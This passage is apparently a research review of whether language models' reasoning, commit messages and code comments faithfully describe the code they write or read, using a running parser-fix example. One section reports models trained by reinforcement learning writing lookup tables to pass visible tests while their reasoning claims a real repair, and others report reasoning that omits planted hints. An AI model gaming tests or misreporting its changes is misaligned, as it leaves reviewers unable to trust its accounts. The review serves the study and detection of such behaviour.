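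- Hallucination, in this scheme, has both faults.

The judge labeled 200 cases twice. In the first round, it labeled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 5 as sound reasoning. The two rounds agreed on 81.5% of the labels. Hallucination became more common as the push got stronger, so the proportions partly depend on the strengths the researchers chose and don't estimate how often models make these errors without the push.

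Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment is evidence that the model can reach its answer without relying on the written reasoning. They acknowledge that their intervention may instead have changed the answer word directly, because they also applied it at the final tokens. That would less easily explain confabulation, in which the reasoning itself changed to fit the wrong answer.

The results were much weaker in the one reasoning model they tried, GPT-OSS-20B. Its probe AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed answers hardly more than the random control did. They suggest that such models make more of the decision during the chain of thought. Some influences may still be detectable before the reasoning begins. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes applied before any reasoning predicted the use of a planted hint as well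 as a language model that read the full reasoning did.

### Whether the tests can recognize faithful reasoning

Testing a faithfulness metric requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created them by giving two copies of a model different false facts, for example that the singer Rihanna is a lawyer in one copy and a researcher in the other. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "No, she is a lawyer" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A useful metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and a metric that scored at random would do so half the time.

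The table gives the share of pairs each metric ranked correctly. The first column covers two models and three of the four tasks. It omits analogies, where Zaman and Srivastava consider the results unreliable because the models often did not adopt the false facts. The other columns cover fact-checking on a Qwen model and compare a graded score (how far the model's confidence in its answer falls) with a yes/no score (whether the answer changes).

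| Test | Range, graded score | Fact-checking, graded | Fact-checking, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace reasoning with dots | 0.585–0.893 | 0.828 | 0.500 |
| Cut reasoning short | 0.435–0.838 | 0.756 | 0.496 |
| Add mistakes | 0.402–0.614 | 0.534 | 0.493 |
| Reword reasoning | 0.385–0.556 | 0.556 | 0.571 |

The yes/no versions, the form in which Lanham and colleagues introduced the tests, were close to guessing. A single unchanged answer is therefore very weak evidence about a single explanation. This does not undo the finding that reasoning matters more for algebra than for elementary science, since that comparison averages over many samples. Zaman and Srivastava also tried a metric that measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer. It scored between 0.499 and 0.512 on the same three tasks, probably because both explanations in a pair support the same answer.

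Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 chains of thought for *FaithCoT-Bench*. The experts marked more than 300 as unfaithful and attributed 41.66% of those to post-hoc reasoning. Of eleven detection methods, a language model that judged the whole chain did best overall, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, out of 100) between 41.6 and 79.2. However, the experts relied on visible signs such as skipped steps, because they could not observe the models' internal process. A language model that reads the same text can agree with them by relying on the same signs, and both will miss an invented reason that shows none of them.

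A third option compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* that comparing the rank order of these influences is more reliable than using cosine similarity, and that training on such comparisons brings answers and explanations closer together. For code, this method could show whether the word "both" depended more on the issue or on the diff. As in the tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues, agreement would not prove that the explanation gives the real reason.

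### From short answers to diffs

A model can settle on "yes" before it writes anything, but it may settle some parts of a diff early and others late, because it writes the diff token by token, often over several edits with test results in between. In the parser example, a model might decide to patch parse_header before it starts reasoning, choose the return value while reasoning, and drop the parse_body check only when an edit fails. A single direction between "yes" and "no" can't represent a whole diff, but a probe could in principle test one of these decisions, such as whether the diff will touch parse_body, given several hundred comparable tasks.

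Tests that cut or corrupt the reasoning also need some adaptation for code changes. Two runs from the same prompt can produce diffs that look different but behave identically, so researchers have to compare behavior or specific decisions. They need repeated runs to measure how much the diffs vary without intervention. These tests apply only to reasoning written before the code.

The effect of difficulty seems the finding most likely to carry over to current coding agents, because Lanham and colleagues and Jia and Mu both found it, using different models and methods. A current coding model can probably add a two-line length check without a plan, but its plan for a bug that spans several files is more likely to shape the patch. This is a guess, because current agents are far stronger than any model in these experiments, and what counts as difficult changes with the model.

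Jia and Mu point out that agents often continue from text they did not write, such as tool output or another agent's notes. Suppose another agent wrongly notes that parse_body checks its own length, and the model leaves parse_body alone for that reason. The explanation "parse_body already checks the length" would then be false but causally faithful. If the model was already going to patch only parse_header, it could confabulate the same sentence. Reading parse_body would show that the claim is false in both cases, but not whether the model left parse_body alone because of it.

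Hint experiments are the easiest to adapt to commit messages and work reports because they need only a prompt, an output and an explanation. A researcher could add to the issue a maintainer's comment blaming parse_header, see whether the model now patches only that function, and check whether the commit message mentions the comment. Young's results suggest that the message would leave it out more often than the chain of thought, though commit messages are short and routinely omit details. Until someone runs such tests, the studies justify some caution about the reasons a model gives in its commit messages.

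None of these experiments measured how often models misdescribe their own output, and an answer such as "B" leaves almost nothing to misdescribe. Their percentages therefore can't show how often explanations of code changes are wrong. Young's 69.7%, for example, is the share of apparently hint-driven answers whose reasoning admits the hint. By that measure, a message that says "Adds a length check to parse_header" would fail for omitting the maintainer's comment, even though it describes the diff correctly. A message that credits the comment but falsely claims to change "both copies" would pass.

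## Experiments on reasoning written before the code

When a model's reasoning leads to a program instead of a one-letter answer, a reader can check whether the program contains what the reasoning described. If the model writes "I'll check the length before copying" and the function has no length check, the code doesn't match the reasoning, whatever happened inside the model. Agreement between the two can't show that the reasoning produced the code, but frequent disagreement means that readers can't rely on the reasoning to know what the code does.

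### Checks in the reasoning and checks in the code

In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) measured how well code agreed with earlier reasoning that said a function would check something. They gave four small open models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, 166 sections from eleven public requirements documents, including those for a password manager and a police case-management system, and asked for C++ code. For each section, a model planned up to five functions, then took them one at a time, writing a few steps of reasoning followed by the code. The researchers ran each model twice, changing only the prompt. The general prompt opened with "Write C++ code", and the secure prompt asked for "secure, robust, and defensive" code with input validation, memory safety and safe resource handling.

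The secure prompt made the models write more about security. Mahmud and colleagues used lists of phrases to count reasoning steps about validation, memory and resources, threats, or prevention. The share of such steps rose from 7.1% to 18.1%, and was still 16.2% after they deleted phrases copied from the prompt. Two annotators labeled a sample by hand and found more security content, and a larger rise, than the phrase lists had detected.

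But security talk increased about as much for requirements that did not concern security (11.2 points) as for those that did (9.8 points). The confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.2 to +2.4 points, so a moderate difference either way remains possible. Only talk of topics such as passwords and permissions rose more for the security requirements. The reasoning also became vaguer, as the share of steps that referred to concrete pieces of code fell from 46.5% to 38.2%. This is fairly direct evidence of conditioning, because changing one instruction in the context altered the reasoning about almost every task, whether or not security was relevant to it.

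Mahmud and colleagues flagged functions whose reasoning mentioned a check and functions whose code contained one, to see whether the code changed too. The table gives the share of functions whose code contained a check.

| Model | General prompt, check mentioned | General prompt, none mentioned | Secure prompt, check mentioned | Secure prompt, none mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 33.5% | 12.9% | 49.9% | 16.7% |
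| DeepCoder 1.5B | 37.6% | 7.3% | 57.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenCoder 1.5B | 37.6% | 16.5% | 49.7% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 29.0% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 33.0% | 11.6% | 54.7% | 19.3% |

So even with the secure prompt, half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check had no check that the flag recognized. Checks were more common when the reasoning mentioned them, but the function's purpose could explain both. A function that validates voucher codes, for example, is likely to have checks in both its reasoning and its code.

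Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the instruction changes the reasoning more clearly than the code. Their counts for checks don't really support this, because both rose by similar amounts. The share of functions with a check in the code rose from 22.9% to 39.2%, about 16 points, while the share whose reasoning mentioned one rose from 49% to 68%, about 19 points. The secure prompt did not make the code more complete. More than a quarter of the functions were stubs (empty, trivial or placeholder bodies) under either prompt, and no model got more than 22% of its sections to compile. After two rounds of repair with the compiler's error messages, more than 80% of the sections were still unusable.

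In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B had to write a function that validates a website's HTML. Its reasoning covered parsing the page, scanning it for harmful content and using a library such as libxml2. The body it wrote contains only comments and `return true`, so the function approves every page. A reviewer who had read only the reasoning would expect the function to check the page. The model may have had no way to carry out its plan, because the prompt forbade `#include` lines, which C++ code normally needs to use a library.

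The flags are also rough, and nobody checked them by hand. The reasoning flag matches words such as "ensure", "empty" and "exception", so a step about returning an empty list counts as mentioning a check. The code flag looks for patterns such as a null test or a size comparison and can miss a check that the function delegates to a helper. It also accepts any check, so if the reasoning for parse_body described a length check and the code tested only for a null pointer, the function would still count as a match. The true share of functions whose code includes the check described in their reasoning could therefore be well above or below half.

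Each model ran only once per prompt, and all four are tiny by 2026 standards. Under the secure prompt, the larger Qwen model wrote the checks it mentioned much more often than the smaller one did. The gap between mentioning a check and writing it might therefore shrink as models improve, although two models are very weak evidence for a trend.

### Sound reasoning, failing code

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, studied much more capable models: OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The models had to write 230 Python functions from open-source projects and implement 111 feature requests from SWE-bench, a collection of GitHub issues. The study used human annotators to judge the reasoning and tests to check the code.

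| Reasoning and code | Functions | New features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, code passes | 170 | 15 | 185 |
| Sound reasoning, code fails | 12 | 44 | 56 |
| Faulty reasoning, code passes | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Faulty reasoning, code fails | 483 | 274 | 757 |

The paper states that 18.5% of sound reasoning led to failing code, but its own counts give 56 of 241, or 23%. The rate also differed greatly between the tasks, at 7% for the functions and 75% for the new features.

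Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to models not following their own steps. That may be right, but the table compares the correctness of the reasoning with the correctness of the code, and code can fail because of problems the reasoning didn't cover, such as a missing import. Reasoning can also be too vague for the code to follow or contradict. One task was to remove "the trailing separator" from file paths. The model's reasoning repeated this instruction, which could mean one separator or all of them. Its code removed every trailing separator, but the tests expected it to remove only one.

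The 757 pairs with faulty reasoning and failing code don't show whether the code followed the reasoning, since it may have carried out a bad plan exactly. The 25 pairs with faulty reasoning and passing code are more useful, because either the code departed from the reasoning or the tests missed an error that both contained. If the code departed from the reasoning, then the reasoning describes a working program incorrectly.

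The annotators' judgments of the reasoning may also have depended on the test results. Those who reviewed failed code could see the test results and a reference solution, which could have made them more likely to find fault. For DeepSeek-R1 on the function tasks, the annotators' judgment of the reasoning matched the test result in all 230 cases.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, directly judged whether code matched its reasoning, though only to clean a data set of paired good and bad reasoning about programming problems. They noticed what they call a "Reasoning-Implementation Gap", where good reasoning comes with failing code or flawed reasoning with passing code. They had GPT-4o decide whether each program implemented its stated plan and discarded those that did not. Two of the researchers then repeated the judgments by hand. They agreed substantially with each other on whether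 the plan was sound and whether the code followed it (Cohen's kappa 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). People can apparently make this comparison fairly consistently.

The training method that Fan and colleagues built does not use it, however. Their method rewards a model for each response as follows:

R = R_format + R_tests + [R_tests = 1] · R_reasoning

R_tests and the bracket both equal 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so the model earns credit for good reasoning only when its code works. They call this a consistency gate, but it checks the code against the tests and not against the reasoning. A model could earn the full reward by describing one algorithm well and correctly implementing a different one. The method does improve the code. The average score over several benchmarks was 58.5%, compared with 54.9% with rewards for format and tests alone.

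*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* examines how much reasoning a model needs to write correct code. Researchers took saved reasoning from four open models, cut it short, and had Qwen3-32B write new code from what was left, with its own reasoning switched off. Keeping only the first half caused no statistically significant loss in accuracy. The largest drop on HumanEval Pro, a set of Python tasks, was from 79.3% to 76.2%.

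The second half of the reasoning may still have affected the code. Qwen3-32B solved 71.1% of those tasks with no reasoning and 76.5% with its own, so accuracy could not fall much. Code written to a different plan can also pass the same tests. The study's bug-fixing results are weaker evidence, because under 9% of the patches passed in any condition. Its labels for the reasoning are more relevant here. In bug fixing, about 46% of the labeled segments located the fault and 37% planned the repair, and a reader could compare both kinds of statement with the diff.

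### A lookup table behind ordinary debugging talk

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, used reinforcement learning to make a model's code and reasoning diverge. In this kind of training, a model produces several answers to each task, and the higher-scoring answers become more likely. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, received buggy programs from coding contests along with some tests. The reward depended only on passing those visible tests.

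A model can earn that reward without repairing anything if it writes a lookup table that returns the expected output for each visible test input. The paper's sample prompt includes a hint not to do this. The smaller model's pass rate on visible tests soon approached 100%, while its pass rate on hidden tests leveled off at about 32% and lookup tables became more common.

After ordinary training, the model's reasoning almost never revealed the table. In one example, the program was supposed to check whether one grid of characters contains another. The reasoning repeatedly mentioned unhandled cases, such as an empty list, and suggested comparing the grids with a sliding window. The code instead matched the inputs of the visible tests and returned a stored "Yes" or "No" for each. As an explanation of the change, the reasoning misdescribes the code and omits the visible tests, which evidently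 shaped the code.

The reasoning came before the code, so it counts as post-hoc rationalization only if the model had in effect chosen a lookup table before it began reasoning. That seems likely, because training had rewarded lookup tables across many tasks, but Jia and colleagues did not examine the model's internals for evidence of this earlier choice.

They describe the problem as information that reaches the code without passing through the reasoning. With X for the prompt, C for the reasoning and Y for the code, they want

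I(X; Y | C) ≈ 0

which means that someone who has read the reasoning learns almost nothing more about the code from the prompt. They also want the reasoning to make the code predictable, and changes to the reasoning to change the code. They tried four ways of pushing a model towards this. All four leave the sampled answers and the rewards alone and alter only how the model's parameters change in response:

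- The update mask stops the tokens of the code from drawing directly on the prompt while the training software computes the change. Whatever the code needs has to come through the reasoning.
- The gradient mask leaves that direct connection working but keeps the update from strengthening it.
- The CoT gradient lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the change in the parameters.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, in a direction chosen to do the most damage, so that relying directly on the prompt becomes less dependable.

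The update mask, the CoT gradient and FACT all made the lookup table appear in the reasoning much more often, but the gradient mask did not help. The CoT gradient gave the steadiest results, and when a language model judged the reasoning behind lookup-table answers, disclosure was nearly complete. The 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The effect also carried over to another task. After CoT-gradient training on math problems without hints, about 90% of the answers that followed a planted wrong hint had reasoning that reflected the hint in some form. Under ordinary training, that share fell over time.

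None of this stopped the models from cheating. The main measure counts a table as disclosed if its code appears in the reasoning, but in the printed examples the sentence before that code still reads "Here is a corrected version". Readers can see the shortcut in the code, but if they only skim the prose, they could still expect a real repair.

This may follow from the goal itself, since the simplest way to make the reasoning contain nearly everything that determines a program is to write the program there. Models also do this without such training. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* includes a case where a model reasoned for 7,430 tokens before giving a 12-line function that was already complete in the reasoning. A draft of the code is good evidence of what the final code will be, but it doesn't tell a reviewer in words what the change does or why the model made it.

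### Hypothesis, experiment, conclusion, patch

Another option is to fix the order of work in the tool, so that the explanation is the log of an investigation that ends in the patch. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable automated debugging via large language model-driven scientific debugging*, built such a tool, which they first described in a 2023 preprint. Their Automated Scientific Debugging, or AutoSD, has a language model follow a procedure that the software researcher Andreas Zeller recommended to programmers:

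1. The model receives the buggy function, the failing test, the error message and, if available, the bug report.
2. It writes a hypothesis about the bug, a prediction, and an experiment. The experiment either prints a value at a chosen line in a debugger or makes a trial edit and reruns the failing test.
3. Ordinary software runs the experiment and adds the result to the log.
4. The model concludes whether the result supports the hypothesis. It can then declare the debugging finished or try again, for at most three rounds.
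5. The software removes rejected hypotheses from the prompt, and the model writes the patch.

The third step here comes from a debugger, whereas most explanations come entirely from the model. For the parser, the model might output the hypothesis that parse_body copies without checking the length, then have the debugger stop the program just before the copy and print the length. If the debugger returns 600, the reader has a fact about the program that the model did not generate.

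The models used to test AutoSD are now several generations old, so its repair scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. Kang and colleagues mainly used an early ChatGPT model. They also tried Codex and CodeGen-6B, but CodeGen-6B failed to keep to the required format in 68% of runs. Their comparison of AutoSD with the same ChatGPT model asked directly for a patch is still useful. Each method had ten attempts per bug. On 200 small Python bugs made by altering correct programs, AutoSD correctly fixed 187 and the direct request fixed 177. On two versions of Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, AutoSD fixed 76 bugs in the first and 113 in the second, while the direct request fixed 87 and 110. AutoSD took almost five times as long as the direct request.

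The model could thus repair most of these bugs without the investigation. For many of them, it might have written much the same patch without a log. In those cases, the log would be an accurate record of experiments that had little or no effect on the patch.

Another test suggests that the log matters to some extent. When Kang and colleagues had the model invent the debugger's replies instead of running the experiments, the share of individual runs whose patch passed the tests fell from 73% to 63%. With real results, patches were 12.4 points more likely to pass when the model had declared the debugging finished than when it had not, but with invented results they were 11 points less likely. False observations in the log made the patches worse, much as inserted mistakes did in the chain-of-thought experiments. This shows that the log can affect the patch, but not that any particular patch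 follows from the log's conclusion.

To test whether the logs help reviewers, Kang and colleagues asked 14 students and six professional developers to judge whether patches were correct. Each participant saw six patches, three of them with AutoSD's log. The log improved accuracy for seven of the twelve bugs, including five of the six from real projects, and reduced it for two. Participants took about the same time with and without the log. Each bug received only about five judgments with the log and five without, so the results for single bugs mean little, though the overall effect on accuracy was statistically significant. For one of the two bugs where accuracy fell, the participants who answered wrongly had accepted the log without much scrutiny. Just over half of the participants were satisfied with the explanations, but only one of the six professionals was. They found the logs wordy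 and wanted links to what the program was supposed to do.

AutoSD does not force the patch to follow the conclusion. Its last step is an ordinary request for repaired code, which the software makes even when no hypothesis has been confirmed. In one real Python bug, the model set a breakpoint on a line that the failing test never reached. It then began to suggest that the test was wrong, confirmed nothing, and produced an incorrect patch that passed the tests. Kang and colleagues write that the explanation "has little connection to the patch". Participants who saw this log judged the patch more accurately than those who did not, probably because the failed investigation made them suspicious, which a polished summary would have been unlikely to do.

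Rejected hypotheses are removed from the prompt for the patch, so if the model has rejected every hypothesis, the prompt contains the original bug information and no part of the investigation. The log can't have influenced the patch in that case, but the tool can still show it to a developer as the explanation.

A model can confirm a hypothesis about a bug and still write a patch that doesn't follow from it. For example, AutoSD could establish in the debugger that both parser functions copy overlong messages, and the model could still add a guard to only one. (AutoSD handles only bugs within a single function, so this would need an extended version.) The log would describe the bug accurately but mislead readers about the repair. Researchers could test whether a patch depends on the conclusion by changing it from "parse_body is unchecked" to "parse_body checks its own length" and keeping the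 rest of the log the same. If the model then stops guarding parse_body, the conclusion was shaping the patch. If it writes the same diff either way, something other than the investigation explains the diff.

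## Tests of how models describe code they are given

In the experiments on reasoning and code, the model wrote both the prose and the program. Other researchers give a model finished code and ask for a description. The code is in the context, so a false statement about it can't come from a failed edit or a missing diff. The model also has no change of its own to justify. These tests therefore give an idea of how often a model would misdescribe the parser diff even if someone else had written it. Some also show whether the model describes what the code does or what it appears meant to do.

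### Commit messages and review comments

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, counted errors in texts that models generated from diffs. They used CommitBench, which pairs GitHub diffs with developers' commit messages, and CodeReviewer, which pairs them with reviewers' comments. They trained three models on each dataset: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and CCT5 (220 million), which was built for code changes. These trained models matched the human texts better than prompted models of up to 72 billion parameters did.

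Two of the researchers then labeled the 1,596 texts that the three models wrote for 268 commits and 264 reviews. They accepted a text if it meant the same as the human-written one. Otherwise, they compared it with the diff and the task, and counted it as a hallucination if it conflicted with the code, contradicted itself, merely copied the input or did not do what the task required.

By this count, 14.2% to 21.6% of the commit messages and 42.8% to 47.0% of the review comments were hallucinations, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues suggest that reviewing is harder because the model has to find a problem as well as describe the change. Their definition also widens the gap, because it counts a review comment as a hallucination if it correctly summarizes the diff but raises no issue, and the two larger models often wrote such comments.

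The most common error in both tasks was contradicting the code. One change to Nomad, a program that schedules work on servers, added a branch for protocol versions below 3, and the model described it as a fix "for protocol version 3". The number is in the diff, but the message names the wrong versions. The false "both" also gets the scope wrong. Here the model had no issue report to copy from, so it seems a model can get the scope wrong just by misreading a diff.

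The percentages are rough. In the second of two practice rounds, the annotators' agreement on commit messages was still modest (Cohen's kappa 0.38), and they had to settle their differences through discussion. A message that repeated a developer's own mistake would pass, because annotators stopped checking once a message matched the human text. An invented reason would also pass if it was plausible and did not conflict with the diff, so the rates don't measure causal faithfulness. The categories don't separate messages that claim too much from those that claim too little. Separating them would help distinguish a drift towards completeness from random errors.

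Liu and colleagues also tried 26 automatic signals for finding the hallucinations. The best single signal was not much better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.57 for reviews and 0.62 for commit messages. Combining signals raised these to 0.69 and 0.75. The most useful signals were the probability a model assigned to the words and how much each part of the input contributed to them, and neither needs a human reference text. But the probability signal was inconsistent, because high confidence in a commit message pointed to accuracy with Qwen and to hallucination with Llama.

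Liu and colleagues give an example that bears on conditioning, in which a generated review asked the developer to pass a parameter that the old and new code both already passed. The actual change, an added `false`, contributed little to the review, while unchanged names such as `tlsClientConfig` contributed a lot. They conclude that the balance between changed and unchanged code is an important cause of hallucination in reviews. Examples are weak support for that conclusion, and their score for the contribution of changed code had an AUC of only 0.52 on reviews when used alone.

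### Comments that contradict the method

An older experiment shows what such errors look like when the model describes a whole method. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, removed the comments from 180 public Java methods and had three models write new ones. At least half of StarCoder's comments, a third of GPT-3's and about a fifth of GPT-4's contained a false statement. They sorted GPT-3's errors into four types:

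- Hallucinated intent: the comment allowed every compression method in a list, although the developer's comment named only four supported ones.
- Hallucinated reference: the comment pointed readers to an `addOption` method that did not exist.
- Lacking context: the comment claimed that a returned object held start and end locations in the source code. The object's class, which the model had not seen, has no such fields.
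- Mischaracterized code: the method returned NaN ("not a number") if a parameter was zero or negative, but the comment claimed that it threw an exception.

The last two types were more common. More context could prevent an error about a class the model hasn't seen, but the line that returns NaN was already in the prompt. Methods often throw an exception when given a bad argument, so the model may have described what such a method usually does. Kang and colleagues did not test where the errors came from, so this explanation is a guess.

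Kang and colleagues looked for a way to detect inaccurate model-written code comments. Nine existing methods, including asking a model whether the comment fitted the code, had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy. The researchers then had a model write tests from each comment and ran those tests on the code. If a comment says that a method throws an exception when given zero, but the method actually returns NaN, a test that expects the exception will fail. Because a single failure might only mean that the model wrote a bad test, they used the share of tests that passed, which was clearly lower for comments that misdescribed behavior than for accurate ones.

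For the parser, this method would turn the phrase "before both copies" into a test that sends an overlong message to parse_body and expects −1. The copy would overrun the buffer instead, so the test would show that the described change is missing without anyone reading the function. Tests can't check claims about what a developer intended or why a model made a change.

### Changing the code and keeping the names

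An error count doesn't show what a description depends on. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, ran a test similar to the diff-swapping test that conditional mutual information suggests. They had a model explain a program, changed one detail of the program's behavior, and had the model explain the changed version in a fresh session. A person then judged whether the two explanations revealed the change. For example, the function `get_min` originally returned the first element of a heap, a structure that keeps its smallest element first. After the researchers changed it to return the last element, GPT-4 still wrote that it "returns the smallest element in the heap".

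On 12 programs built for the experiment, GPT-4's explanations revealed 76.5% of the alterations in single functions but 17.3% in multi-threaded programs, which run several tasks at once. On 50 programs written by people, GPT-4's explanations revealed 49.3% of 150 alterations and GPT-5.2's revealed 85.3%. GPT-5.2 was also better at identifying the alteration as a bug, which means distinguishing what the code should do from what it does. This large improvement is a good reason not to apply error rates from 2024 to current models. But GPT-5.2 still missed 22 of the 150 alterations, and the comparison did not include the multi-threaded programs, where GPT-4 had done worst.

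A miss in this test can be an omission rather than a false statement. In another case, the altered function no longer returned a value, but neither explanation had mentioned the return value. Khatib and colleagues counted such vague explanations together with false ones. Both kinds are useless to a reviewer who wants to know whether parse_body has a check, but only a false explanation would lead the reviewer to believe it does.

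Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed a program's functions and variables without changing its behavior. The new names were either placeholders such as `var0` or names from an unrelated program. The models generally did worse as the names became less informative. With misleading names, their outputs often moved towards the meaning the names suggested. Neither changes to the prompt nor extra training removed the effect. It was smaller in a control task about the types of variables, where the model could work out the answer from nearby code.

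The main models in that study, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are old. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) provides a little evidence from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It reports that wrong but plausible names persisted when the model reconstructed deliberately obscured code.

Names are also useful to a model. *When Names Disappear* (2025) describes a model that summarized a program's purpose when it had the original names, but narrated the code line by line when it had only placeholders. A line-by-line commit message for the parser would report that the function compares two numbers and may return −1, leaving readers to work out its purpose. But names can mislead a model when they overstate what the code does. If `parse_body` were named `parse_body_checked`, a model might well describe it as checked.

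### When the program has a bug

An explanation that wrongly says "both" describes the intended repair instead of the actual one. Two studies that first appeared in 2024 tested whether a model follows what a buggy program was meant to do or what it actually does, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2024), in *Specify What?*, had GPT-4 write formal specifications for C programs. A specification states what a function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its result. They put typo-like bugs into eight programs and generated three specifications per program with each version of the prompt. When GPT-4 could infer a program's purpose, it tended to specify that purpose, so its specification for a program that classifies triangles, for example, contradicted the altered code. If a bug was obvious, GPT-4 usually ignored it and specified the intended behavior,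 and occasionally it repaired the code despite an instruction not to change it.

Granberry and colleagues also cite an experiment by Johansson and Smallbone (2023), in which GPT-4 stated the intended properties of a subtly buggy program, apparently because it inferred them from the function names. Their own results include a counterexample, a program that measures how many edits separate two strings, where GPT-4's annotations followed the code of the nearby loops. The study shows that annotations can follow a program's intent instead of its code, but not how often they do, because it used only eight buggy programs and gives no count of each outcome.

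In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis studied test oracles, the parts of tests that state the expected result, and they later extended the work to newer models. They showed each model a Java method and a test, then asked it to say in one word whether the test's assertion was correct. Each correct assertion appeared both with the original code and with a version containing an injected bug. A model would accept the assertion both times if it judged by the intended behavior, but only with the original if it judged by the code it was shown.

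The table gives the share of correct assertions that each model accepted when the prompt also included the documentation and the whole class.

| Model | With the original code | With buggy code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 65.4% |

All five models accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was buggy. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that models follow the code's actual behavior rather than its expected behavior, but their table supports a weaker claim. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model of the five, reacted most strongly to the bugs, yet it still accepted about two thirds of the assertions that the buggy code contradicted. It may have overlooked some bugs and relied on the documentation in other cases, and its one-word answers don't show which.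 The models also saw buggy code only when they judged assertions, not when they wrote their own.

So the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because both code and intent influenced the models in the second study. The remaining difference probably has several causes.

Names in the code can affect how well models describe it. The tests in the table came from EvoSuite, a program that generates tests with generic names. In a separate experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues took tests written by developers and replaced test names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` with names like `test0`, and variable names with names like `var0`. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the fullest prompt fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. In the specification study, renaming a function from `testme` to `Bsearch` noticeably improved GPT-4's specification of a binary search, although its reasoning had already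 identified the algorithm under the old name.

The tasks are also worded differently. A specification describes what a program should do, whereas "correct" in the question "Given the previous data, is the following assertion correct?" can reasonably mean "correct for this code". Konstantinou and colleagues tried warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy, and also tried having it summarize the method first. Neither changed the pattern, so a clearer instruction is not enough by itself.

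An assertion is also much more specific than a summary. It names a value that the model can look up in the code, while a model writing a summary or a specification can choose which details to mention. In one case, a model rejected a correct assertion and explained that the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the implementation. As the chain-of-thought experiments showed, such an explanation may not give the real reason for the answer, but it does show that a model can also mistake what the code does for what it is supposed to do.

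Finally, other text in the prompt can influence what a model says about code. When Granberry and colleagues added a tool's warnings about number overflow, GPT-4 wrote mainly about permitted ranges of values, even for a program it had recognized as a triangle classifier. When they added two test cases whose inputs were all 0 or 1, GPT-4 required the inputs to lie between 0 and 1, although nothing in the program justified that limit. In each case, the added text set the scope of the claims, as the issue report may do with "both". Marking which tests had failed had less effect, and GPT-4 still did not consistently recognize the buggy code.

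When a model writes a commit message for its own bug fix, it usually has descriptive names, an issue report that states the intended behavior, and an open-ended request for a summary. All three make it more likely to describe what the code is meant to do instead of what it does. Neither study included issue reports or commit messages, but if their results extend to this case, a model is probably more likely to falsely write "both" in a summary than to wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether parse_body checks the length.

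### Masking parts of a bug report

The issue report is the part of the context most likely to supply the intent. In *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*, Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026) measured how bug reports influence patches. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B the faulty function and the bug report for each of 319 real Python and Java bugs. They then removed sections of the report in different combinations, generated new patches, and calculated how much each section changed the result.

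The bug description had a larger share of the influence in successful repairs than in failed ones. Software version information had a larger share in failed repairs, though this difference was not statistically significant for gpt-oss-20b. In one case, according to the report, certain fields came back as null when the program should have skipped them. Claude did not write the single null check that would have fixed this.

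Ehsani and colleagues call misdirected attention a key factor in failed repairs, but their evidence is a correlation. A vague description might cause both the failure and the reliance on version numbers. The scores for each report also add up to 100, so they show which section mattered most but not whether the report mattered much. In a finer analysis with Qwen3-32B, removing any single component of the report left the patch unchanged for 64 of the 319 bugs, which suggests that the report sometimes mattered little.

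Although Ehsani and colleagues speak of "attention", they did not use the model's attention weights, which set how strongly each position in the text draws on the positions before it. A large weight on the words "parse_header and parse_body" would show that the model drew on that position at some step, but not that the output would have been different without those words, because later steps can discard what an earlier one retrieved. By the later layers, each position also carries information from other positions, so a weight on one word may reflect information from another. Removing the words and generating the output again tests their effect directly.

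Masking can also mislead, because a report with a sentence missing may read oddly and the patch may change for that reason alone. Repetition in a report causes the opposite problem. If both the title and the body of the parser issue named the two functions, removing either mention would probably change nothing, and each would seem unimportant. The section-level analysis reduced this problem by removing sections in combination, but the finer analysis removed only one component at a time. For the same reason, rewriting the parser issue to see whether "both" disappears would work only if the rewrite removed every mention of parse_body.

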